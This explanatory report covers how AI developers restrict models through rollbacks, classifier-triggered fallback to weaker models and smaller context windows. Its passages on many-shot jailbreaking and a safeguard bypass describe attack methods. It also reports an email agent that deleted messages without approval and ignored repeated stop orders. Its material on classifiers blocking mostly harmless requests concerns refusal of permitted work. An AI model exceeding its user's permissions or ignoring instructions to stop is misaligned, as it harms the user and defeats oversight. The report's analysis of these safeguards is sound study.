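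In September 2025 Anthropic reversed changes to the software that runs its models, without changing the models themselves. One faulty change, made on August 25, occasionally caused Claude to insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or write code with obvious errors. Anthropic rolled it back on September 2. Another change interfered with how Claude chooses its next token. Anthropic reversed that one for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Claude Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing complaints consistent with the same fault. It also reversed the change for Claude Sonnet 4, although it had been unable to reproduce the problem there. These faults affected quality rather than safety, but the Sonnet 4 decision is a good example to follow in a safety incident, because a developer does not have to prove that a component caused the problem before reversing it if the reversal has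 few drawbacks.

The second fault also shows why restoring a single part can be difficult. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that sometimes discarded the most likely token. In August it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which then appeared. A developer that restores an old component alongside newer ones may likewise create a combination it has never tested.

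A developer can also limit a rollback to one product. In April 2026 Anthropic removed a line in Claude Code's system prompt that limited the length of Claude's messages, after finding that it made Claude worse at programming, with a 3% drop on one test. Anthropic found the line by removing parts of the prompt one at a time and measuring the effect of each. The line was never in the API, so other companies' software was unaffected. If the fault had been in Claude's weights, correcting Claude Code alone would have left everyone who used the API exposed to it.

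Rolling back a classifier involves a simpler tradeoff. If a developer loosens its cybersecurity classifier and then finds that hackers are getting through, it can restore the stricter version, but that version will again wrongly flag legitimate work by the hospital security team from the earlier example.

### When an older version is no remedy

A rollback can't remove a danger that the older version shares, as GG showed. O'Brien and colleagues' form of full withdrawal can therefore include one or more previous versions when the developer does not know whether going back would solve the problem. In their hypothetical case of the model that hijacked other customers' requests, the company refuses to bring back any earlier model until it has checked whether that model could do the same.

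Whether an older version will help depends partly on the source of the danger. If an update introduced the danger, the version before it is a good candidate. If users have found a new way to use the model, such as running it as an agent, the same technique may work on the previous version. Going back a whole generation can help when the danger depends on capability, as in the pathogen example, because a weaker model may be unable to design one. In the leaked-weights case, O'Brien and colleagues also imagine officials and companies discussing whether to return other developers' models to less capable versions. Those models might have no fault of their own, but the same attacks could get past their filters.

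The developer may also have retired the older version. If it has deleted the weights, it cannot restore that version. If it has kept the weights but reassigned the servers to other models, or changed its software so that the old model no longer runs, restoring it may take days. In an emergency, the developer would have to restrict or withdraw the current version until the older one is running.

Sometimes the older version works but lacks features that customers have since started using. Suppose an update lets a model read scanned documents, and the law firm starts sending it scans of old leases. After a rollback, those requests may fail, even though the firm's program worked before the update. OpenAI faced a milder form of this problem when it chose GG over an even older version.

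An older model can bring back dangers that its successor had reduced. Returning from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol would give people a model that refuses far fewer jailbreaks, though it would also be less capable, which might matter more. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the charity Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, so restoring GPT-4o to fix an unrelated danger could have harmed vulnerable users. The developer can use its newest classifiers with the older model, but it should test them together, because the older model may fail in ways that the classifiers were not built to catch.

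### Why a rollback can break applications

A rollback is safe for customers whose software worked with the older version only if that software has not changed since. Once a customer has rewritten the software's instructions, adjusted its settings or built new features around the update, the changed software is as untested with the old version as it would be with a new model.

Anthropic began adjusting Claude Code a few weeks before releasing Claude Opus 4.7, because the new model tended to write more than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. One adjustment was an instruction limiting message length. In wider testing, the instruction lowered both models' scores, so it was a mistake even for Opus 4.7. It also reached users of Opus 4.6, who didn't need it. Anthropic now requires changes made for one model to apply only to that model. If another company's software lacks this separation, a rollback would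 leave it sending the old model instructions written for the new one.

Customers can even adapt to a fault. After Anthropic corrected the way Claude chooses tokens, it said some users might benefit from readjusting *top-p*, a setting that excludes unlikely tokens. Anyone who had tuned it while the fault was present had based their choice on the wrong behaviour. Some people also preferred the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI removed; Jang said they had liked its outgoing personality, particularly for brainstorming and design.

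The model name an application requests affects whether a rollback reaches it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports that the API name chatgpt-4o-latest was an alias for the most recent model in ChatGPT. If the alias followed both the update and the rollback, an application that used it would have switched to a more flattering model and back within a week, without any change to its code. An application that requested a dated snapshot would have avoided both changes. But if the danger had been in that snapshot, customers using it would have remained exposed until OpenAI withdrew it or they chose another.

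The sooner a developer rolls back an update, the less time customers have had to adapt to it. OpenAI began reversing its update three days after the release was complete, so few companies can have rebuilt much around it. Anthropic took almost five weeks to reverse another change to Claude Code, one that reduced how long Claude thinks by default. By then, a team could have rewritten its instructions to suit the shorter thinking, and would have had to test them again when the old default returned.

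## How is one model substituted for another on selected requests?

A rollback changes the model for every customer, including those who never asked for anything dangerous. Targeted substitution changes it only for requests that a classifier flags. The law firm's leases still go to the developer's strongest model, while a request for malware goes to a weaker one.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it warned that people could misuse the model's skills in areas like cybersecurity to cause serious damage. It therefore designed Fable 5 so that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry in its place. A small group of approved organisations got the same underlying model as Fable 5, under the name Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

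Amazon researchers soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for almost three weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model returned with a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8.

This substitution may have removed little danger. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified for the Amazon researchers, and cited this as one reason to consider the bypass minor. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may refuse such a request, but if it complies, the switch doesn't hinder the attacker. Substitution helps only when the fallback model is worse than the original at the dangerous task or more likely to refuse it.

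### From a flagged request to an answer

Suppose the hospital's security team has a program that sends suspicious files to Fable 5 and asks what each file does. One of the files contains malware, and a classifier flags the request.

Anthropic checks every request, so the checks need to be fast. On Claude Opus 5, a later model, the check has two stages, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* in the newsletter The Batch. A probe reads the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes while processing text, and passes anything suspicious on for a closer check.

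The hospital's program then receives a normal reply with the HTTP status code 200, which means success, rather than an error code in the 400s or 500s. The reply's stop_reason field, which records why the model stopped writing, has the value "refusal". Another field usually gives the category. Besides cyber and biological harm, Anthropic's current documentation lists help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a general category for everything else.

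If the hospital has not set up a fallback, the staff get no answer. To get an answer from another model, the program has to include a "fallbacks" setting in its request. Anthropic then runs the same request on the fallback model and returns a single response, which contains the name of the model that answered and a marker where one model took over from the other.

The customer can set fallbacks to "default", which leaves the choice of model to Anthropic, or name up to three models for Anthropic to try in order. The default is less work because Anthropic picks a suitable model for each category and updates its choices over time. But the hospital's fallback model could then change without anyone at the hospital deciding to change it. Naming a model lets the staff test it on their own files first.

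Customers can name only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as substitutes for Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*. With few exceptions, each named model must also support every feature the request uses. Otherwise, the API rejects the request at the start, even if no classifier would have flagged it.

Not every refused request goes to another model. Anthropic recommends no fallback for requests that try to extract the model's reasoning, and advises customers to reword the prompt instead. A program can trigger this refusal by accident, for instance by asking for a "reasoning" field in every answer. Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's newest models, has classifiers but no automatic fallback, so a customer's software has to detect the refusal and send the request to another model.

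### When the classifier stops an answer halfway

A classifier may not flag a request until the model has started to write. What happens next depends on whether the customer is *streaming*, which means receiving the answer piece by piece as the model produces it.

When a response is streamed, the text already sent stays in place and the fallback model continues from it. The hospital could get a report on the malware with two paragraphs by Fable 5 and the rest by Opus 4.8. Anthropic passes the fallback model only the text of the unfinished answer, leaving out Fable 5's reasoning and any half-written instruction to a tool. Opus 4.8 therefore has to continue the answer without access to any plan Fable 5 had made for the rest.

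Without streaming, Anthropic discards the unfinished text and the fallback model starts again, so the hospital gets a report written entirely by one model. This is also safer than streaming, which can't take back text the user has already read. If the customer has no fallback, Anthropic advises discarding the partial answer, because a program that expects only a few sentences may treat it as complete.

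A program that streams a response can also record the wrong model. The model's name comes at the start of the stream, so if the switch happens later, the program has already recorded Fable 5 as the source. To identify the substitute, it has to check the handoff marker or the usage record at the end.

### The rest of the conversation

After the switch, the flagged material stays in the conversation, and the chat software resends it with every new message, so Fable 5's classifiers would probably flag it each time. Anthropic avoids this with *sticky routing*, which sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, as long as they include the fallback setting.

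To recognise the conversation, Anthropic stores a hash, a short code computed from the earlier messages, along with the name of the model that answered. It does not store the messages for this purpose. The routing is not guaranteed, so the customer's software has to handle the case where a request goes to Fable 5 again.

Sticky routing can hide how often the fallback model answers. When a request goes straight to Opus 4.8, the response has no handoff marker, because no model declined that request. If the hospital counts markers, it might record one substitution in a conversation where Opus 4.8 wrote thirty answers. It could get the right number from the usage record in each response.

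Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that when a program has several agents, only the agent that received the refusal moves to the fallback model, while the others stay on Fable 5. Each agent's requests also need their own fallback setting, because fallback cannot be turned on for a whole account. The easiest requests to overlook are those the program builds separately, for example when a user presses a "try again" button.

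### Billing and overload

At first, Anthropic did not charge for a request that Fable 5 refused before writing anything. By September 2026, it was charging for such refusals in three categories: biology, the development of competing models, and the extraction of reasoning. The charges are meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and Anthropic chose the categories where it measures few false positives. Cybersecurity requests refused before the model writes anything are still free. If a classifier stops an answer partway, the customer pays for the input and any text the model had already written.

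The user also pays for the fallback model's answer, at that model's price. A biologist with a harmless question can therefore pay twice, once for a refusal and once for a weaker model's answer. Charging for refusals makes sense as a way to deter attackers, who may need thousands of attempts, but it also means Anthropic earns money from some of its classifiers' mistakes.

Switching models partway through a long conversation would cost much more if Anthropic did not adjust the price. Each model has its own *prompt cache*, a stored version of text it has already processed. Bricken and colleagues put the price of writing text into the cache at 1.25 or 2 times the normal input price, and the price of reading it back at a tenth of the normal price. Writing a 100,000-token conversation into the new model's cache would therefore cost as much as 125,000 ordinary input tokens at the lower rate, while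 reading it from the old model's cache would cost as much as 10,000. Anthropic refunds the difference through what it calls a fallback credit. The refund is automatic if Anthropic handles the switch, but customers whose own software resends the request have to claim it within five minutes.

If the fallback model is overloaded, or the customer has reached its rate limit for that model, Anthropic returns the original refusal with the name of a model to try directly. Suppose a customer sends 1,000 requests a minute to Fable 5 and may send 20 a minute to Opus 4.8. If classifiers flag 1% of the requests, Opus 4.8 can answer all ten. If Anthropic then responds to a new danger with a stricter classifier that flags 5%, or fifty requests a minute, thirty of them will go unanswered. Customers therefore need spare capacity on the fallback model, because a stricter classifier can suddenly increase demand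 for it.

The fallback setting doesn't protect customers from ordinary outages. If Fable 5 is overloaded, the program gets an error and Opus 4.8 never receives the request. Customers who want a substitute in that case have to arrange one separately.

### Refusals that look like successes

Suppose the hospital's program sends 10,000 requests in a day with no fallback in place, and the hospital's team watches only for error codes. Server errors cause 40 requests to fail, and Fable 5's classifiers decline another 300. The team's dashboard will show a failure rate of 0.4%, although 3.4% of the requests produced no answer.

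The program won't recover by itself either. Many programs automatically resend a request after an error, but a refusal doesn't return an error, and Fable 5 would usually decline the request again anyway. Anthropic advises customers to count refusals separately, count the responses that a fallback model wrote, and set an alarm for any gap between the two numbers.

Refusals are especially easy to miss in batch jobs, where customers submit many requests at once and collect the results later. Anthropic labels a refused item in a batch "succeeded", and its automatic fallback doesn't work for batches. If the law firm submits a batch of 5,000 contracts on Friday evening, it has to search Monday's results for refusals and resubmit those contracts to another model.

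Even professional testers can miss a refusal. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, makes a program called Inspect for evaluating models. By default, Inspect usually gives a refused task a score of zero, which UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes as indistinguishable from a genuine failure. Testers can set Inspect to raise an error instead.

Whether another model answers the refused requests can greatly change a result. In *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, The Batch reported how the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5 declined, the score was 93.18%, the second best of any model. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%, in 94th place. Without a fallback, a customer with similar questions would have had over a third of them go unanswered.

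### Substitution in chat products

People who use Claude through its website, its apps or Claude Code get the fallback model without setting anything up. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that Claude reruns the blocked request on an Opus model in the same conversation, shows a notice about the switch and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back.

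Users can turn automatic switching off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message or send it to a weaker model. This suits someone who would rather reword a question than switch models partway through a long project.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a court file could trigger a switch to another model because one exhibit describes how a computer virus works, and may not know which page caused it.

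The replacement model depends on the request's subject and the model the user chose. This table combines Anthropic's guidance on Fable 5 with its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Requested model | Offensive cybersecurity | Biology with possible harmful uses | Building the most advanced language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | An Opus model |
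| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No substitution | No substitution |

Opus 5 can replace the stronger Fable 5 on biology requests, while Opus 4.8 can replace Opus 5 on cybersecurity requests. Anthropic considers Opus 5 less able than Fable 5 to carry out the long research projects that could make biology dangerous, but it is more cautious about Opus 5's hacking skills. A developer that used one fallback model for everything would have to choose the weakest, and its biology users would get worse answers than necessary.

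The notices did not originally cover every restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with a covert limit on its usefulness for AI research, which Anthropic soon reversed after a backlash.

Anthropic leaves automatic switching off in the API, where the request may come from software instead of a person. A person can read a notice and judge whether the new answer is good enough, but the law firm's program might depend on behavior specific to one model. The drawback is that customers who haven't read the documentation get refusals when they could have had answers.

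A developer can also switch a request to a model that it expects to respond better, rather than to a weaker one. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would pass some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at greater length before it answers. OpenAI was trying to prevent careless replies to vulnerable people, whereas Anthropic uses a weaker model because the danger lies in what Fable 5 can do. A mistaken switch probably does less harm in OpenAI's case, since the user may only have to wait longer or get a reply in a different tone.

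### Why most substitutions affect harmless requests

When malicious requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about nearly every request it flags. If a developer receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, a classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

It will catch 99 malicious requests and miss one. It will also wrongly flag 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 requests, or about 10,000, so the fallback model will answer about 10,100. Only about 1% of those substitutions involve misuse, and the rest affect people like the hospital's security team.

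This happens because misuse is rare. If 10,000 of the 10 million requests were malicious, the same classifier would catch 9,900 of them and still flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly half of the substitutions would be justified. A developer therefore can't work out from the classifier's accuracy alone what share of substitutions affect innocent customers. It also has to estimate how common misuse is, which is hard because attackers disguise their requests.

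The developer could loosen the classifier. If a looser version wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless requests but caught only 90% of the malicious ones, it would wrongly flag about 9,000 fewer harmless requests and let nine more malicious ones through. That is probably a good trade if the danger is a crude phishing email, but probably not if one answer could help someone make a biological weapon.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the *safety margin*, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Some of the blocks that users see as mistakes are therefore intended. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

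The best argument for substitution over refusal is that many flagged requests may be harmless. When 99 out of every 100 are, a developer that refuses them all turns away 99 people to stop one. If it substitutes a model that lacks the dangerous skill, most of the 99 still get a useful answer, so the developer can use a larger safety margin.

### Long sessions and agents

A small risk on each request adds up over a long piece of work. If a classifier flags each request with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one flag in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

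If a classifier flags 0.1% of requests, a session of 50 requests has about a 5% chance of at least one flag, and an agent that makes 500 requests to finish a task has a 39% chance. A classifier that chat users rarely notice will therefore interrupt many of a company's long agent runs.

Sticky routing makes the effect on agents larger still. Suppose an agent makes all 500 requests in one conversation, finishes within the hour, and stays on the fallback model after the first flag. On average, the fallback model will answer about 107 of the 500 requests, or 21%, even though the classifier would flag only 0.1% of all requests. For a 50-request session under the same assumptions, the share is 2.5%.

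Real flags cluster, so they affect fewer sessions than the same number of independent flags would. A programmer repairing a login system may set off the cybersecurity classifier repeatedly, while a colleague working on the colours of a website never does. If 1,000 sessions of 50 requests each produce 50 flags in total, independent flags would affect about 49 sessions, but flags in groups of ten would affect only five. Most customers are therefore better off than the formula implies, but those affected have many more requests flagged.

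### How often Anthropic's classifiers step in

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is close to the result for 50-request sessions at a flag rate of 0.1%, but Anthropic's rate per request could have been higher if its sessions were shorter or the flags clustered. The figure also includes genuine misuse, and it averages people who ask about viruses every day with people who never do.

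Outside testers saw higher rates because they asked harder questions, many of them scientific. The Batch reported that Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks in the Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests from the company Artificial Analysis. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for agents, Fable 5's safeguards activated on about 35% of tasks. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. These tests are a poor guide to ordinary use, but a drug company should have expected a rate above 5%.

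The rate has changed several times since then. The classifier that Anthropic added when Fable 5 returned flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should catch, retrained the classifier, and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its tests. People asking about symptoms or lab results benefited most. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug research.

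In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised Claude Code users about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of that reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. The 60% therefore overstates how much better the classifier has become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. The reduction still matters to customers. If the flag rate in the example fell by 60%, an agent making 500 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one flag instead of 39%.

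Anthropic's less capable models cause fewer interruptions. The Decoder reports that the cybersecurity classifiers on Opus 5 trigger about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but Anthropic acknowledges in its safety report on Fable 5.1 that the model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. A customer whose harmless work often touches on security might get more consistent results by choosing Opus 5 from the start.

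None of these percentages shows what share of flagged requests were malicious. Anthropic would have to publish that figure for outsiders to judge whether the disruption was worthwhile. Reducing false positives may not change the share much. In the example with 10 million requests, an 85% cut in false positives would still leave about 1,500 harmless requests switched to the other model, along with the same 99 malicious ones, so about 94% of the switches would still affect innocent users.

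Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

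## What does a smaller context window prevent, and what does it break?

A fallback model may have a smaller context window than the model it replaces. A developer can also shrink the window of a model it keeps in service. O'Brien and colleagues list shrinking the window as a restriction because a model that can "remember" less of the earlier text is less capable. But both attackers and ordinary customers can work around part of this loss.

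### Dangers that depend on length

Many dangerous requests are short. A question about how to make a nerve agent takes perhaps twenty tokens and the answer a few thousand, so both would fit in a window far too small for the law firm's leases.

Some attacks need long prompts. In *many-shot jailbreaking*, an attacker fills the prompt with invented conversations in which an assistant answers dangerous questions, then adds a real question at the end. The model tends to continue the pattern, and more examples generally make the attack work better. At 200 tokens per example, a window of 1,000,000 tokens holds about 5,000 examples, and a window of 200,000 holds about 1,000. A window small enough to stop this attack would probably not fit most contracts.

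A smaller window also hinders work that involves a lot of material at once. Suppose a hacker wants to find security flaws in a program with a million tokens of code. If the model's window is 200,000 tokens, the hacker can split the code into six pieces, have the model take notes on each, and then ask it to compare the notes. The model will still find the flaws that lie within one piece, but it will miss some that involve two distant parts of the program, because its notes will leave out details that turn out to matter.

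Agents can get around the limit in a similar way, by writing their progress to a file and reading it back at the start of the next session. Anthropic recommends planning for this when an agent works over several sessions. It also offers *compaction*, which summarises earlier parts of a conversation so that it can continue past the limit. OpenAI's *Compact a response* describes a similar function. A developer that shrank the window for safety reasons would also have to switch off compaction, but customers could still write their own version. The restriction would make a long attack slower and less reliable, but a determined attacker could continue.

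A limit on length works better when the length of the conversation is the problem and the user isn't trying to evade the limit. If a chatbot has spent an hour telling a man that he has discovered a new branch of physics, making him start a new conversation removes that praise from the model's context. This helps less if the product has a memory of past conversations, or if he pastes the old conversation into the new one.

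### Bing's five-turn limit

Microsoft tried this in February 2023, soon after it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Fortune (2023) reported that the chatbot insulted some early users and professed its love to others.

After the first week, Microsoft traced the trouble to long conversations. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reports that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or answer in a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft suspected that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

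Microsoft then capped conversations at five turns, each consisting of a question and a reply, and daily use at 50 turns. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, and the earlier conversation was cleared from the model's context. Microsoft justified the cap in another *The new Bing & Edge* post, reporting that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

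Those figures leave out the people the cap affected most. Microsoft had reported trouble in conversations of 15 or more questions, but the cap also cut off conversations of 6 to 14 turns, which were mostly too short to have that problem. The post does not say how many of these there were.

Users complained, and within a week Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. It also stopped counting ordinary searches towards the daily total, according to Endicott in *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. Microsoft then added a counter below each reply because users had trouble predicting when they would have to start again. By June 1 the limits had reached 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

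Thirty turns is twice the length at which Microsoft had first seen the fault. The company was still improving the model, so the cap was probably a stopgap. It was a reasonable one, because Microsoft could impose it within days and loosen it gradually. It is hard to tell how much the cap helped, because Microsoft's two posts give no figures on strange replies before and after. In April, Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) still listed the turn limit as its remedy for "conversational drift", while the company looked for other remedies.

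The cap also did little damage to other companies' software, because it applied to a chat product. Someone whose conversation ended could see why and retype the important parts in a new one. A program that sends requests through an API can't do that unless its programmers have written code to handle the limit.

### A request that no longer fits

Suppose the law firm turns its program into a chat tool for lawyers who negotiate leases. Halfway through a negotiation, a request has these parts:

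| Part of the request | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | 6,000 |
| Descriptions of tools | 14,000 |
| Leases and amendments | 150,000 |
| Conversation so far | 40,000 |
| Room reserved for the answer | 16,000 |
| Total | 226,000 |

The request easily fits in a window of 1,000,000 tokens. If the developer reduces the window to 200,000, the request is 26,000 tokens too long. The input alone is 210,000 tokens, so the request would be too long even if the model wrote nothing.

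If the API rejects the request, the lawyer gets no answer, but the error message can't be mistaken for a list of clauses, and the firm learns about the problem at once.

The firm's program could instead drop the oldest messages. If the conversation has twenty exchanges of 2,000 tokens each, the program has to drop the first thirteen to make room. The lawyer gets an answer in the usual form, but the model writes it from less than half of the conversation.

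Dropping documents would leave out about a sixth of the leases and amendments. This is safe if the program can identify which ones are irrelevant. If it drops relevant ones, the answer will omit any liability clauses they contain, and the lawyer may conclude that there are none.

Summarising the conversation keeps more of it. The program would have to compress 40,000 tokens into 14,000, and the result would depend on what the summary left out. Summarising works best when it begins before the conversation reaches the limit. But when a developer suddenly shrinks the window, the existing request is already too long for the model to read in one go, so the program has to summarise it in pieces.

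Customers who fall back to an older Claude model may have to write their own compaction program. Anthropic offers automatic compaction only for Claude 4.6 and later models and for Claude Mythos Preview, all of which have a 1-million-token window on its own API. Models with a 200,000-token window need compaction sooner but don't have the automatic feature.

A shorter answer would not make this request fit, but it could make a slightly smaller one fit. If the conversation were 25,000 tokens long, the input would total 195,000 tokens, leaving 5,000 for the answer. Claude 4.5 models and newer accept such a request and stop writing when they reach the limit, so the lawyer would get less than a third of the 16,000 tokens the firm had allowed for. The response includes a marker showing why the model stopped, but a program that ignores it could file a partial list of clauses as if it were complete.

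Anthropic accepts up to 600 images or PDF pages per request on models with the large context window, but only 100 on models with the small one. A 300-page scanned lease would therefore fail on a model with the small window, even if its tokens fit.

A quick test after the change might not reveal any of this, because requests grow as work proceeds. For example, an agent that starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and tools and adds 4,000 at every step will fill a 200,000-token window after 45 steps and a 1,000,000-token window after 245. A programmer who tests the agent on a ten-step task will see it finish normally.

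### How a constraint can disappear

Now suppose the lawyer began the conversation by writing, "Ignore the 2024 amendment. The parties never signed it." The amendment is still among the documents because it arrived in the same folder as the leases. For thirteen exchanges, the model leaves the amendment out of its answers.

At the next question, the program drops the oldest messages to make room, including the lawyer's warning. The model still has the amendment but no reason to ignore it. It reports that the landlord's liability is capped at £50,000, cites the right page of the amendment, and formats the answer as usual.

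The program has returned no error, and a colleague who checked the answer against the documents would find the quotation accurate. Only someone who remembered the first message would see the mistake. The firm's standing instructions don't help, because they were written for all its lawyers and don't mention this amendment.

Something similar reportedly happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, who was testing an open-source agent called OpenClaw on her email. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. She then asked it to suggest what to delete or archive in her real inbox and wait for her approval. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Yue explained that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that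 the agent lost her original instruction. It began to delete and archive hundreds of emails.

This is Yue's own account. The cause was a summary rather than truncation, but the effect was the same, because the agent kept the task and lost the condition attached to it. The lost condition does not explain why the agent carried on after she had told it several times to stop.

### Whether prompts above the limit inevitably fail

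O'Brien and colleagues wrote in footnote 81 that prompts too long for the context window will inevitably fail. Some software has to either reject or alter these prompts.

Anthropic's API rejects requests that exceed the context window, and OpenAI's does the same by default, according to *Create a model response*. A customer who has kept the default will therefore discover the problem on the first request that is too long.

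According to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, models before Claude 3.7 Sonnet could silently truncate a request when the prompt and the planned answer together exceeded the window. The footnote was therefore probably less accurate when O'Brien and colleagues wrote it than it is now.

OpenAI has changed its documented rule for customers who choose automatic truncation instead. *Documentation issues*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes earlier wording under which the setting dropped items from the middle of the conversation, whereas the newer wording has it drop them from the beginning. If the behaviour changed too, the lawyer's warning about the amendment would have been kept under the old rule and dropped under the new one, without any change to the firm's program.

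Automatic truncation may also cut more than it needs to. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, another forum post, a user reports that truncation reduced any input over about 75,000 tokens to around 72,000, on several models with far larger windows. If that happened to the law firm, it would lose about two thirds of its 210,000 tokens of input without getting an error message. The post is one customer's experience and may describe a temporary bug.

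Truncation can also happen in software between the user and the API. Chat products such as Claude's website can drop the oldest material as new material arrives. When a request is too long, Claude Code retries with less room for the answer, although Anthropic notes that this can't work if the conversation nearly fills the window. Strands Agents, a library for building agents, raises a named error and leaves the customer to decide what to do. A company that combines several such products may not know which of them, if any, shortens its prompts.

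The footnote therefore holds for customers who keep the default settings, whose applications fail visibly. If some layer truncates or summarises the input, the application keeps running and may fail without showing an error. A visible failure is usually better for the law firm, because a lawyer who sees an error can split the documents or read the lease.

A developer can avoid the problem by choosing a substitute with an equally large window. Anthropic does this for Claude Fable 5 on its own API, where both permitted fallback models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, also have windows of 1 million tokens. But in June 2026 Anthropic listed Opus 4.8 with a window of 200,000 tokens on Microsoft Foundry, a Microsoft service that gives customers access to other companies' models. A customer there could have chosen a substitute by name and found that its window was a fifth of the expected size.

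### The end of Anthropic's long-context beta

A real reduction of this size took place on April 30, 2026. In August 2025, Anthropic had started a public beta, or trial, that let some customers use a window of 1 million tokens with Claude Sonnet 4. One of them, iGent AI, said the larger window let its programming agent work on real software in sessions lasting several days. The beta later covered Sonnet 4.5 as well. Customers opted in by adding a header, a line of settings, to each request.

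Anthropic announced in its *Release notes* that after April 30 the header would have no effect on either model, and that requests above 200,000 tokens would return an error. This matches the prediction in footnote 81. To stay on Sonnet 4, an agent like iGent's would have had to run shorter sessions or use some form of summary.

Anthropic was retiring a trial feature, not responding to a danger, and its customers could easily move to Sonnet 4.6, which offered the large window without a header and, according to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, at the standard price. In a safety emergency, customers might get no notice, and the newer model might be the dangerous one.

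Even with notice and an alternative, other companies had work to do. The code change *Remove deprecated 1M context beta header for Sonnet 4.5* deleted 26 lines from Zed, a text editor for programmers, and added two. It left a copy of the header in the part of Zed that reaches Claude through Amazon's cloud service, noting that this might need a separate cleanup. The work was small for Zed because its programmers only had to remove an option. A customer whose documents exceeded the new limit would also have had to change models or redesign its prompts.

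### Windows that shrink without a new limit

The same text can take up more of the context window after a change of model, because the new model's *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, may split it into more pieces. If it produces 20% more tokens, a 200,000-token window holds only as much text as a window of about 167,000 tokens did before. A request that used to take 180,000 tokens now takes 216,000 and fails, even though the text and the stated limit are unchanged.

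The increase can differ between kinds of text, so a firm that tests only English contracts may underestimate it for Greek ones. Rollbacks can also cause problems. If the newer model splits text into fewer tokens, customers may add documents to fill the extra space, and the restored model will not have room for them.

A model's reasoning can also use up the window. Anthropic automatically removes the reasoning from earlier turns on its older models. On Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, their successors and some other recent models, it keeps the reasoning by default and counts it as input. If such a model reasons for 3,000 tokens per turn, a 30-turn conversation will contain an extra 90,000 tokens. Customers can have the old reasoning cleared, but they need to know that it is kept. Anthropic's documentation from June 2026 mentioned only the automatic removal.

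One customer seems to have had this kind of problem when moving an application from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. *Responses API*, a forum post by the customer, describes frequent errors about the size of the context window, even though the instructions and users' messages were short. The customer suspected that OpenAI's system was adding search results or old messages to the input. GPT-5 also has a smaller window than GPT-4.1, so the application may always have sent this much text without reaching GPT-4.1's limit.

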